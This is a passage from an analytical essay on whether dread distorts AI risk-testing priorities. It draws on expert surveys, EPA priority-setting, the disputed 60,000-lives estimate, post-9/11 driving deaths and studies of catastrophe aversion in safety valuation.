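Ease of testing explains two of the omissions, because neither power centralization nor a race between companies is an ability that a model has or lacks. It doesn't explain the omission of false information, which researchers test for constantly. Frameworks more likely leave that out because other work already covers it. More than half of the questions in the *Bench-2-CoP* analysis were about models making things up, and companies have commercial reasons to measure this because customers complain about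 wrong answers. Dread would also predict this omission, since hardly anyone dreads a wrong answer, but nothing in the ratings requires that explanation.

Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm. The step from level 4 to level 5 counts the same as the step from 1 to 2, although it can represent a million more deaths. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people has a mean severity of 3, and so does one with an even chance of doing nothing or killing two million. The expected deaths are 50 for the first and one million for the second.

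The chance of catastrophe is more informative, and it somewhat supports the developers' lists. Experts thought weapons and cyberattacks were about 1.6 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as false information, but only 1.2 times as likely as power centralization, and the intervals overlap. These ratios also treat all catastrophes as equal, so a pandemic that kills 500 million people is in the same level as a financial loss of $100 billion. If the worst outcomes from weapons are far worse than a million deaths, expected harm alone could justify the extra attention. But Saeri and colleagues also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as more than 100 million deaths, which would raise the expected harm from power centralization.

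Experts also rated the risks on the assumption that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks (a reduction of about 43%), from 18% to 11% for power centralization (about 39%), and from nearly 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics (more than half). So experts don't seem to think the risk from weapons is unusually easy to reduce, although the researchers did not ask which precautions would work.

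### When experts named their top concerns

In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Competitive dynamics, which had one of the highest severity scores, was not in the top five.

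Saeri and colleagues report the largest gap between severity and concern for overreliance and unsafe use, such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency or becoming emotionally dependent on one, which ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. They suggest that salience may explain the gap, because experts picking top concerns were choosing among risks outside their own fields, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture well.

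If salience is the reason, it worked in the opposite direction from dread, because overreliance is a quiet, familiar harm and experts see people trusting chatbots every day. This resembles the finding that people estimate how common causes of death are from cases among people they know. The question's wording could also explain the gap, because it covered risks "causing harm" of any size. Someone certain that overreliance will do moderate damage can reasonably choose it over an unlikely disaster.

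Dread could explain why weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but the experts also gave that category one of the highest chances of catastrophe. The study therefore contains no clear case of experts being more concerned about a frightening danger than their own estimates justify.

The survey has several weaknesses as a test. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated risks they had chosen to study. Nearly 80% came from Europe or North America. While 163 people claimed expertise on the lack of transparency in AI systems, only 84 claimed it on weapons and cyberattacks. That category also mixes biological weapons with computer viruses and armed drones.

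Saeri and colleagues also note that people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe from security threats than from gradual social change. This matters most here because availability would then affect the severity ratings themselves. If vivid images raised the experts' estimates for weapons, agreement between their ratings and the developers' lists would show only that both groups have the same images in mind. The dangerous capabilities category adds to this problem because it closely resembles the abilities that developers had been publicly testing for two years.

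The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea about a risk could split the points evenly and so give catastrophe a 20% chance, close to the average for the two highest risks. People divided car failures among the branches of a diagram in a similar way, and their answers depended on which branches they saw.

### What is left for dread to explain

Dread could account for two features of the lists that the other explanations only partly explain, though the lists would probably look much the same without it. First, the lists exclude harms that kill people separately, such as bad medical advice, even when many die. Dread might have strengthened that choice, but monitoring also suits scattered harms better than a release test does. Second, every list includes biological weapons, while Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. Dread might have strengthened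 this choice too, but a pandemic could also kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

Internal documents could give more direct evidence. Anthropic already commits to explaining in its risk reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. A list of the dangers a company considered and rejected, with the probability, severity and testability its staff assigned to each, would help far more. If the company repeatedly chose frightening dangers over dull ones with higher scores, dread would be a likely explanation. Monthly budgets by domain would also help. If spending rose after a frightening news story, without new evidence about models, the increase would be hard to explain by expected harm.

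An experiment could isolate the effect of dread. Researchers could ask people who run AI assessments to divide a fixed budget between two imaginary dangers that have the same probability, number of deaths in a single event, cost of testing and prospects for prevention. In one, a terrorist uses AI to spread a disease. In the other, an AI system that controls hospital pumps gives thousands of patients a fatal dose on the same night. Half of the participants would read plain descriptions and half would read graphic ones. If the group that read graphic descriptions gave more money to the disease than the other group did, dread would be influencing the budget. If the disease got more money even with plain descriptions, researchers would need to ask why, because participants might believe that a terrorist is more likely to attack again than the pumps are to fail again.

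## How far can public fear pull priorities away from expected harm?

Fear seems to have had little influence on which AI dangers companies test for, but AI testing is only a few years old. Governments have been choosing between other hazards for much longer, and priorities in American environmental policy have sometimes been closer to public opinion than to specialists' estimates of risk. It is much harder to estimate how many deaths this causes. The best-known figure, 60,000 a year in the United States, includes deaths from every kind of inefficiency and is based partly on rules that never came into force.

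### The case against following fear

*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes Stephen Breyer's complaint, in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, that government spends a lot on small problems and too little on large ones. Breyer, who became a US Supreme Court justice in 1994, proposed a new body of specialists from many fields to move resources from the small problems to the large ones.

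The case against following public fear is strongest when it focuses on the people who lose out. Suppose a regulator has $10 million, enough to prevent harm from either a feared chemical that would kill one person or a less alarming hazard that would kill fifty. If public alarm sends the money to the chemical, 49 more members of the public die than if it had gone to the other hazard. Nobody protests on their behalf because nobody knows in advance who they are, but each of their deaths matters as much as the one the regulator prevented.

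Availability and probability neglect can both make a small risk look large. Sunstein also points to some common beliefs about chemicals, citing Slovic's surveys of toxicologists and the public. Many people think a substance is either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between, and that some risks can and should be removed completely. Someone who thinks this way will want the last traces of a chemical cleaned up, even if the first stage removed most of the danger and the last stage costs the most.

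In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that a government should respond to groundless fear of a trivial risk by informing people, not by reducing the risk, and that it should act on serious risks even if they frighten nobody. He wants the public's considered values to count, including any special opposition to risks that are catastrophic or fall mainly on poor areas, but not its factual mistakes. Values and mistakes can be hard to tell apart, as his later dispute with the legal scholar Dan Kahan shows.

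Joe Biden, then a senator, raised a similar difficulty at Breyer's confirmation hearing. He said Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but fear reactors more anyway. He thought it presumptuous to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. If he was right, some of what Breyer called poor priority-setting was the public's choice. The argument from lost lives also depends on two factual claims, that spending follows fear rather than danger and that moving the money would save more people.

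### What the Environmental Protection Agency's staff found

About 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems for *Unfinished Business* (1987), a review of the agency's own priorities. Morgenstern, the agency's director of policy analysis, describes the method and results in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

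Four groups each ranked the problems by a different kind of harm: cancer, other illnesses, harm to nature, and losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility. They considered the risk that remained under existing controls, and did not combine the four rankings. The staff had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but had to guess how much danger came from hundreds or thousands of others.

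The table compares some of their results with the agency's effort and with national polls. The poll categories only roughly match the agency's.

| Problem | Risk, as EPA staff judged it | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | medium or low | high | high |
| Indoor air pollution | high for health | low | low |
| Consumer products | high for health | low | low |
| Global warming | high for nature and property, low for health | low | low |
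| Workers' exposure to chemicals | high for health | low | medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | high | low | high |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its staff's risk estimates. The first four rows fit this well, but the last does not. The public worried about chemical accidents and the staff agreed that the risk was high, yet the agency did little about them. Something other than fear must also have influenced the agenda.

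The law was one such influence. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, pointed out that the EPA worked under about a dozen environmental statutes, often with different standards, and had little freedom to set priorities across them by risk. But fear may have influenced the statutes too. Sunstein argues that social pressure helped produce the Superfund law on cleaning up abandoned waste sites, because people did not want to seem indifferent to the danger. If so, public alarm in one decade determined what the agency had to work on in the next.

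AI assessors could face the same problem. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice already name particular dangers. If one turns out to be minor, companies may have to keep testing for it until the rules change.

Morgenstern did not think the mismatch proved the EPA wrong. Some risks, such as industrial pollution of rivers, were low because the agency had worked hard on them, and they might rise again if it stopped. This defence works less well for hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without much past effort. The staff had also left out whether risks were voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, which may have been what the public cared about.

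The staff also did not consider how easily the agency could reduce each risk, so the study could not show that moving money would save lives. Morgenstern suspected it would, because the first steps against a neglected problem tend to be the most cost-effective. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) put public and private spending on environmental protection at about $100 billion a year.

### The estimate of 60,000 lives

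*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of what 587 life-saving measures cost per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, which is about 150 times the medical figure.

Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the research, then used national data on 185 measures to calculate what would happen if the money moved to the most cost-effective ones. They estimated that the United States could save another 60,200 lives a year for the same money, or save the same number of lives as before and spend $31.1 billion a year less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". Sunstein also cites this work as evidence that better priorities could save tens of thousands of lives.

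*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) found serious problems with the data. Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, was not a neutral reader, since she had opposed Graham's appointment to a powerful White House post. But her main objection concerns a matter of public record. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental rules of the kind the EPA would issue. The agency never put 79 of those 90 into effect, so no money was being spent on them that could have paid for vaccinations instead.

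Tengs told the Senate that the calculation had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as not implemented at all. It must therefore have treated at least 59 of these missing rules as partly or fully in operation. She explained that experts had thought some of the controls might be in use even though no rule required them. Heinzerling finds this implausible, because companies have little reason to pay for very expensive controls that mostly benefit other people.

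The measures that were never adopted also weaken the claim that fear drives regulation. The most expensive of the original 587 was a control on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved, and no agency had proposed it. The EPA had often rejected other measures because their costs seemed greater than their benefits. Most of the toxin controls that looked cost-effective were already in force. At least for these chemicals, regulators seem to have avoided many of the least cost-effective controls.

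Other choices made controlling toxins look worse than it was. Some measures appeared more than once, with different cost estimates, and one appeared five times. The calculation ignored damage to nature and illnesses that don't kill. It also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted for about an eighth of a year today. This matters a great deal for cancer, which often takes decades to develop, and would matter even more for a distant catastrophe. Heinzerling points out that at 5%, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

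More than half of the possible gain was in medicine, where one cheap measure is for doctors to advise smokers to quit. Heinzerling calculates that less than 2% could come from moving the EPA's resources between its own programmes. If lives saved follow the same proportions, that is at most about 1,200 of the 60,200. A defender of the estimate could reply that the aim was to move money out of toxin control altogether, but that is possible only if the money was being spent there.

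Misplaced fear could still partly explain the neglect of dull dangers such as smoking. But doctors also fail to give good advice for other reasons, such as habit and lack of time, and the calculation did not separate these from fear. Tengs objected to critics who treated the work as a study of the EPA or of regulation. The figure of 60,200 is a disputed estimate of inefficiency from all causes, and nobody knows what share of it comes from fear.

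None of this shows that American spending was efficient. The one large opportunity Heinzerling found in the data on toxins was reducing radon, an undramatic gas, in homes. The EPA's staff, using a very different method, had also judged radon to be a serious and neglected risk.

### Driving instead of flying

Public fear can also cause deaths without changing government spending. After terrorists crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Air travel was down 20% in October, 17% in November and 12% in December compared with a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2006, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*) estimated how many people died because they drove instead.

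He compared fatal road crashes in each of the next 12 months with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. Crashes had already been about nine a month above that average earlier in 2001, so he subtracted nine from each month's excess. This left 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four planes. Crashes were above the average in all 12 months and returned to normal when the increase in driving ended.

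After the September 11 attacks, driving increased most on the roads that long-distance travellers would use. Traffic on rural interstate highways was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, whereas before the attacks it had been growing by about 1%. Gigerenzer had no record of who had switched from planes to cars, so this evidence of a switch is indirect.

Extra driving may not explain all the deaths. The 1,505 crashes amount to an increase of about 4%, but driving on all roads grew by about 3% that year, only about 2 percentage points more than the normal 1%. The new journeys could have been unusually dangerous, or upset people could have driven badly. Deaths from bad driving would still be a result of the attacks, but not of avoiding planes.

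*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier version of the study, warns of the ecological fallacy. National totals can't show that the people who gave up flying were the ones who drove more, or the ones who died. Gigerenzer accepts that his figure is an estimate and that he could not rule out every other explanation.

People in other countries reacted differently. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) found in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that Londoners used the underground less and cycled more after the bombings of July 2005. Over the next six months there were 214 (15.4%) more cyclist casualties than expected, and no detectable rise in car accidents.

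The harm from avoiding a frightening technology evidently depends on what people use instead. If an accident scares patients away from a medical AI system, some will see a doctor, who may be better or worse than the system, and others will get no advice.

### An invented example with three AI dangers

Suppose an assessor is deciding what one team should test for the next month, and that companies act on whatever the team finds. All the figures in the table are invented.

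| Domain | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Share that one unit prevents | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Unsafe AI health advice | certain | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2% | 30 |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Unsafe health advice has the highest expected harm, but the next unit of testing saves more than three times as many lives when applied to the pandemic risk. A team that ranked domains by expected harm alone would therefore choose the wrong one to test next. The EPA's ranking had the same limitation, because it did not include how easily the agency could reduce each risk.

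Now suppose fear has inflated the assessor's 0.1% estimate of the yearly chance of the pandemic. One unit of testing there saves 10% of a million lives, multiplied by the true yearly chance. At a chance of 0.03%, that is 30 lives, the same as testing health advice. If the estimate is three times too high, the true chance is about 0.033%, the unit saves 33 lives, and the pandemic is still the best choice. If the estimate is ten times too high, the unit saves only ten lives and the pandemic drops to last place. To decide whether to test the pandemic risk first, the assessor only needs to know whether the true chance is above 0.03%.

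Correcting for public fear has its own risks, because underestimating a danger can lose more lives than overestimating it. If the true chance is 0.01%, an assessor who believes the inflated figure saves ten lives instead of 30, or 20 fewer. If the true chance is 0.1% and the assessor divides it by ten to correct for supposed panic, the assessor assigns the unit to health advice and saves 30 lives instead of 100, or 70 fewer. Other figures could reverse this comparison.

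A threefold overestimate of the pandemic's probability does no harm when choosing where the next unit of testing goes, but it can misdirect a whole budget. Suppose there are 12 units, and each prevents the same share of whatever harm remains in its domain. An assessor who believes the 0.1% figure will assign all 12 to the pandemic, because even the twelfth seems to save 31 lives. If the true chance is a third of that, the 12 units save about 239 lives a year. The pandemic still deserved to come first, but assigning three units to it and nine to health advice would have saved about 340.

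### Should the costs of fear count as harm?

Expected harm covers every outcome, including those that fear helps to cause. If someone gives up flying out of fear and dies on the road, that death counts as much as a passenger's death in a hijacking. Expected harm also includes the harm to patients who refuse a safe treatment after an AI accident, and the benefits lost when a government bans a useful system in a panic. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2008) describes a bias towards action, in which people who face a frightening but unlikely danger exaggerate how much good a precaution will do.

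An assessor who includes the harm caused by public fear can easily count the same fear twice. In the invented example, suppose the attack on infrastructure would also frighten patients away from safe AI systems in hospitals, causing another 4,000 deaths. Those deaths belong in the calculation, and they raise expected deaths from 200 to 280 a year. A unit of testing then saves 28 lives, still slightly fewer than the 30 for health advice. But suppose the assessor has also mistakenly doubled the probability to 4% because the attack is so easy to imagine. Expected deaths rise to 560, a unit of testing seems to save 56 lives, and infrastructure moves ahead of health advice.

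Survey respondents may rate an attack on infrastructure as worse than its death toll alone would justify because they are already thinking of the panic and distrust that would follow. If the assessor gives the attack extra weight because of their answers and then adds the harm from the panic separately, the assessor counts the panic twice, even if everyone has estimated the attack's probability correctly.

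Some reactions to an accident also do good, so only their net harm should count toward the total. Stricter rules after Three Mile Island were expensive, but they may have prevented later accidents. People who lose trust in a company that hid a fault are better informed than before. Avoiding AI can also save lives. In the invented example, AI health advice kills 1,500 people a year, and a scare that sent some of them to a doctor would prevent some of those deaths.

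Even when fear does damage, more testing may not be the best way to reduce it. Gigerenzer suggests telling people that driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. This would cost far less than new security measures, though he doesn't expect facts to change everyone's behaviour. For AI, clearly explaining existing tests might reassure people for less money than running more tests, although reassurance can backfire.

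Sunstein accepts that regulators need public confidence to do their work. An AI testing body that ignored what people feared most could lose its funding and then be unable to test for anything. It might therefore be sensible to spend some effort on a feared danger that would not otherwise deserve it, provided that someone works out how much harm would result from diverting that effort. In the example, moving one unit from the pandemic to infrastructure loses 80 lives a year, so the public confidence gained would have to be worth at least that loss.

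If public fear adds to a danger's score, campaigners and companies have an incentive to frighten people, because doing so can move the danger up the ranking without any new evidence about AI. An assessor could guard against this by counting only what people are likely to do after an accident, such as giving up a safe treatment, and ignoring how frightened they say they are beforehand. But this leaves out the distress of people who are already afraid, which is a harm in itself.

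## Do people value preventing one large disaster above preventing many separate deaths?

Even with the probabilities right, some people may still think a million deaths in one pandemic are worse than a million deaths scattered over many years. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for preventing one event with many deaths over preventing the same expected number of separate deaths. If people keep this preference after thinking it through, a ranking by expected deaths leaves out something they care about, but there is much less reason to add it if they drop it once they see what they would have to give up. In most surveys, people either don't have the preference or lean towards preventing the separate deaths, but most of the questions involve fewer than 1,000 people.

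Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion by comparing risks that have the same expected deaths but a different spread of outcomes. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill ten people and another has a 1% chance of killing 1,000. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the first hazard, a "catastrophe-accepting" person prefers the second, and a neutral person is indifferent. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed amount of money per life.

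### How a small exponent can decide the ranking

The standard model of catastrophe aversion raises the number of deaths to a power:

score = p × nᵃ

Here p is the yearly probability of an event, n is the number of people it kills and a is the attitude to catastrophe. When a is 1, every death counts the same. A large event counts for more than its deaths alone would suggest when a is above 1, and for less when a is below 1.

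The table applies this to the earlier example of a pandemic (a 0.1% yearly chance of a million deaths), unsafe health advice (1,500 separate deaths a year) and an attack on infrastructure (a 2% chance of 10,000 deaths). Each death from health advice is its own event, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the score for health advice is the same whatever power is used.

| Value of a | Pandemic | Health advice | Infrastructure |
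|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 1,500 | 80 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 3,980 | 1,500 | 500 |

The pandemic ranks above health advice once a reaches about 1.03, which is too close to 1 for any survey to distinguish. The decision about where to send the next unit of testing is slightly less sensitive to a, because testing prevents a larger share of the pandemic risk than of the harm from bad advice. If testing works by making the pandemic less likely, the pandemic stays first until a falls below about 0.91.

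The ranking also depends on what counts as one event. If the assessor treats a year's deaths from health advice as a single total of 1,500 and raises that total to the power a, the pandemic scores higher only when a is above about 1.06.

The formula values individual deaths unequally. When a is 1.1, preventing the last of the million pandemic deaths is worth about 4.4 times as much as preventing a lone death from bad advice, which is hard to justify to the family of the person who followed that advice. When a is 0.9, the unfairness is reversed, and the last pandemic death counts for less than a quarter of a lone one.

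### What people choose when the question is about accidents

Officials and engineers long assumed that the public was catastrophe averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones that did less harm overall.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that the evidence didn't justify the power formula, or any formula based only on the number of deaths, partly because accidents also have signal value. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or 300 people. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although, according to Rheinberger and Treich, reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

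A more careful test comes from research that London Underground commissioned on how much to spend on safety, after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. About half of all deaths on the Underground could be expected to come from accidents that kill ten or more people, so placing a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents would have changed its budget. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that people did value Underground safety more highly than road safety, but that the possibility of large accidents did not contribute to this difference.

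Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe how the study worked. In early 1994, 222 people in small discussion groups read a statement that 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than 25–30 deaths in separate ones. Only 20% agreed and 67% disagreed. (Rheinberger and Treich's review treats the 67% as people who thought separate accidents were worse, but anyone who thought the two equally bad would also have disagreed.)

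The participants then chose between two safety schemes with the same cost, each expected to prevent 25–30 deaths over 25 years. One prevented deaths in large accidents and the other in small ones. Of the participants, 46% preferred the small-accident scheme, 23% preferred the large-accident scheme, and 31% thought them equally good. Those with a preference also said how many small accidents the company would have to prevent for them to consider the schemes equally good.

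On a simple average of these answers, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. But averaging ratios is misleading. If half a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the average ratio of A to B is 1.25, and so is the average ratio of B to A. The researchers later switched to giving each person's preferred option a value of 1 and the other option a fraction, then comparing the averages, which lowered the figure to 0.79.

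Some participants doubted that spending money could prevent large accidents, because each one has its own unpredictable cause, and this may partly explain the result. The question told them to assume that both schemes would work, but people who didn't believe this could have chosen the small-accident scheme even if they thought large accidents were worse.

British Rail had taken the opposite view, on the advice of experts. In 1994 it set a value of £2 million for preventing a death, 2.8 times the figure for road deaths. This value applied where a hazard threatened many people who had little or no control over it, or where the risk was already high. The rail industry dropped the higher value in 2003, after the public had repeatedly failed to support it. In a 1998 study, only 20% of 130 people thought that the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road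 safety. Soon afterwards, 31 people died in a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. The researchers then questioned another 150 people, all from the London commuter area, and the share rose only to 23%. It should have risen further if people's views on large accidents depended on how easily they could recall one.

The largest British surveys did find a premium for preventing deaths in large accidents. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports surveys from 2006 in which 1,033 people answered questions at home and 1,957 online. People valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing the death of one passenger in an ordinary train accident. For a large fire in a tunnel, the figure was 1.11.

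These numbers are close to 1, but they have large effects in the formula. If a "large" accident kills 30 people, a premium of 1.18 corresponds to an a of about 1.05. The AI pandemic then scores about 2,000, ahead of health advice. The Underground figure of 0.79 corresponds to an a of about 0.93, which gives the pandemic a score of about 380, far behind health advice.

Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results from studies in which people make choices about other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. Two of the mixed results come from a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under one programme, 400 people will die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the options mentioned only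 deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they mentioned only lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. When James Druckman later described both deaths and lives saved in each option, 43% chose the certain outcome. Because preferences can reverse with the wording, it is hard to call either catastrophe acceptance or aversion a considered preference.

### Sharing a risk fairly makes a disaster more likely

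Some of the thirteen results are really about fairness. In a 1988 study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 53 people were asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. If everyone got the same small dose, each islander would have a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners got it, they would have a 5% chance and the southerners 15%. Expected deaths were ten either way, and all but one participant chose equal doses.

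The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses give a wider spread of possible death tolls. But the spread is only slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal doses. Participants probably didn't notice the difference, and they nearly always preferred the option they also called fairer.

Behind this lies a result that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980: when people's risks are independent, a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Two people are enough to show it. If one faces a 20% chance of death and the other faces none, they can't both die. If each faces 10%, expected deaths are still 0.2, but there is now a 1% chance that both die. More generally, let their risks be m + d and m − d. Expected deaths are 2m whatever d is, and the chance that both die is

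(m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²

This is largest when d is zero and the two people share the risk equally. Anyone who wants above all to avoid double deaths should therefore concentrate as much of the risk as possible on one person.

In 1982, Max Hammerton and two colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others or let each of the 100 face a one-in-100 chance of death. Sharing the risk meant a 26% chance of at least two deaths. Of the 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

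Keeney's proof depends on each person's risk being independent of everyone else's, which fits islanders with separate doses better than it fits AI users. A fault in one widely used model could harm all its users on the same day, so the same fault could create both equal risks and a high chance of disaster. By fixing it, an assessor could reduce both each user's risk and the chance of disaster.

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft is defective. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that they all die. Each person's risk is 25% either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together, because then hardly any outcome leaves a bereaved survivor. By contrast, the American president and vice-president travel separately because the country needs one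 of them alive. Both choices depend on what happens to the survivors, and an assessor can count bereavement or the loss of a government as harms without applying an exponent to the number of deaths.

Rheinberger and Treich suspect that a dislike of unequal outcomes is the main reason for catastrophe acceptance. That could be a decent motive when choosing between two groups of islanders, but it is a poor guide to the largest risks. Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when either nobody dies or everybody does, and by that standard a risk of human extinction would count as the fairest kind of risk.

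### Paying more to avoid a dreaded death

A *dread premium* is the extra amount people would pay to avoid a death from a dreaded cause rather than an ordinary one. It differs from catastrophe aversion, since people can dread a murder with a single victim, but both often apply to a large disaster.

In *Dread risks* (2006), Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues tried to separate dread from the size of a risk. They told 157 people the average yearly chance of dying from various causes, and each person adjusted the figures to fit their own life. With the risks labelled only "Accident B" or "Accident C", participants said how big an increase in one would be as bad as a fixed increase in the other. Later they made the same comparisons knowing what the causes were. Suppose someone at first thinks an extra ten chances in 50 million would be equally bad for both risks, but after learning the causes thinks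 ten more chances of one would be as bad as 20 more of the other. The sizes of the risks haven't changed, so the doubling measures dread.

By this measure, people dreaded dying in a rail accident 8.65 times as much as being killed as a pedestrian, and dying in a fire in a public place 5.8 times as much. They dreaded murder most. These figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers, and they depend heavily on the type of average used. For rail accidents, the median was 3.1, and the ordinary average was more than 14,000 because a few people gave extremely high answers.

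Yet in the 1998 study, people valued preventing a rail death only 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Chilton and colleagues think people's dread of rail accidents is offset by their knowledge that such accidents are very rare, because people care less about reducing a risk that is already small. The team tested this explanation with a regression on values for a few causes of death from different surveys, and acknowledged that the sample was extremely small.

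But rarity isn't a convincing reason to pay less. Of the 157 participants, 112 preferred to increase the smaller of the two unnamed risks, to bring them closer to the same level. The researchers show that with risks this tiny, a strictly rational person would hardly mind which one grew. People's dread may therefore be real, and a rule of thumb about small numbers may hide it when they put a value on safety.

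In *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007) recommended that the British regulator that funded their work use the same value for preventing a death from any of the causes they had studied. An AI-assisted attack would also be dreaded and improbable, so a survey of this kind might find no premium for preventing it, even among people terrified of it.

Cancer has been an exception. In 1999 Britain's Health and Safety Executive argued for valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the usual figure. Jones-Lee and Spackman point out that this premium combines several things. Cancer often appears decades after exposure, which may reduce what people would pay now to prevent it, but it also usually involves a long illness, which people may want to avoid for its own sake. A separate team in the 2007 research programme asked people to choose, as citizens,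 between life-saving programmes. The factors that mattered most to them included the victims' age, who was to blame, and how long the victims suffered before death, especially if they had three to five years of serious pain. If a cancer premium is really for avoiding years of pain, an assessor can count the pain directly. The same would apply to a slow death from a disease that someone made with AI's help.

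### Limits that build in an answer

Some regulators have built an attitude to catastrophe into their rules with a frequency-number limit, which sets the highest yearly frequency they will tolerate for accidents that kill at least a given number of people. The limit is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. If the slope is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and the limit is neutral toward catastrophe. If the slope is steeper, they must be more than ten times as rare, and the limit is catastrophe averse.

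British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually extend this limit to other death tolls with a slope of 1, meaning that the highest tolerable frequency falls tenfold when the death toll rises tenfold. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites has a slope of 2, so the same rise in deaths lowers the tolerable frequency a hundredfold.

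| Deaths in one accident | British limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British one for accidents with ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter for those with 1,000. A limit that tightens this steeply as the death toll rises can lead to more deaths. One chemical plant might have a one-in-5-million chance each year of killing 100 people, and another a one-in-200,000 chance of killing ten. The first plant breaks the Dutch limit and the second doesn't, although the second has two and a half times the expected deaths. Both are well within the British limit.

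British policy also gives some weight to whether deaths happen together. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for sites with major chemical hazards, judgements about what precautions are reasonable must take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by leaving out scattered deaths altogether.

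Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theory behind them. The surveys also provide little support for limits with a slope of 2, which is far steeper than anything the British rail studies found.

### From thirty deaths to a million

The formula quickly gives absurd results when these findings are extended to larger numbers of deaths. In a 2010 experiment on road accidents, Rheinberger estimated an a of 0.84 from choices that involved one to six deaths a year. At that value, each death in a pandemic that kills a million people would count for about a ninth of a lone death. Preferring to prevent several separate car crashes rather than one bad one doesn't imply accepting that weighting.

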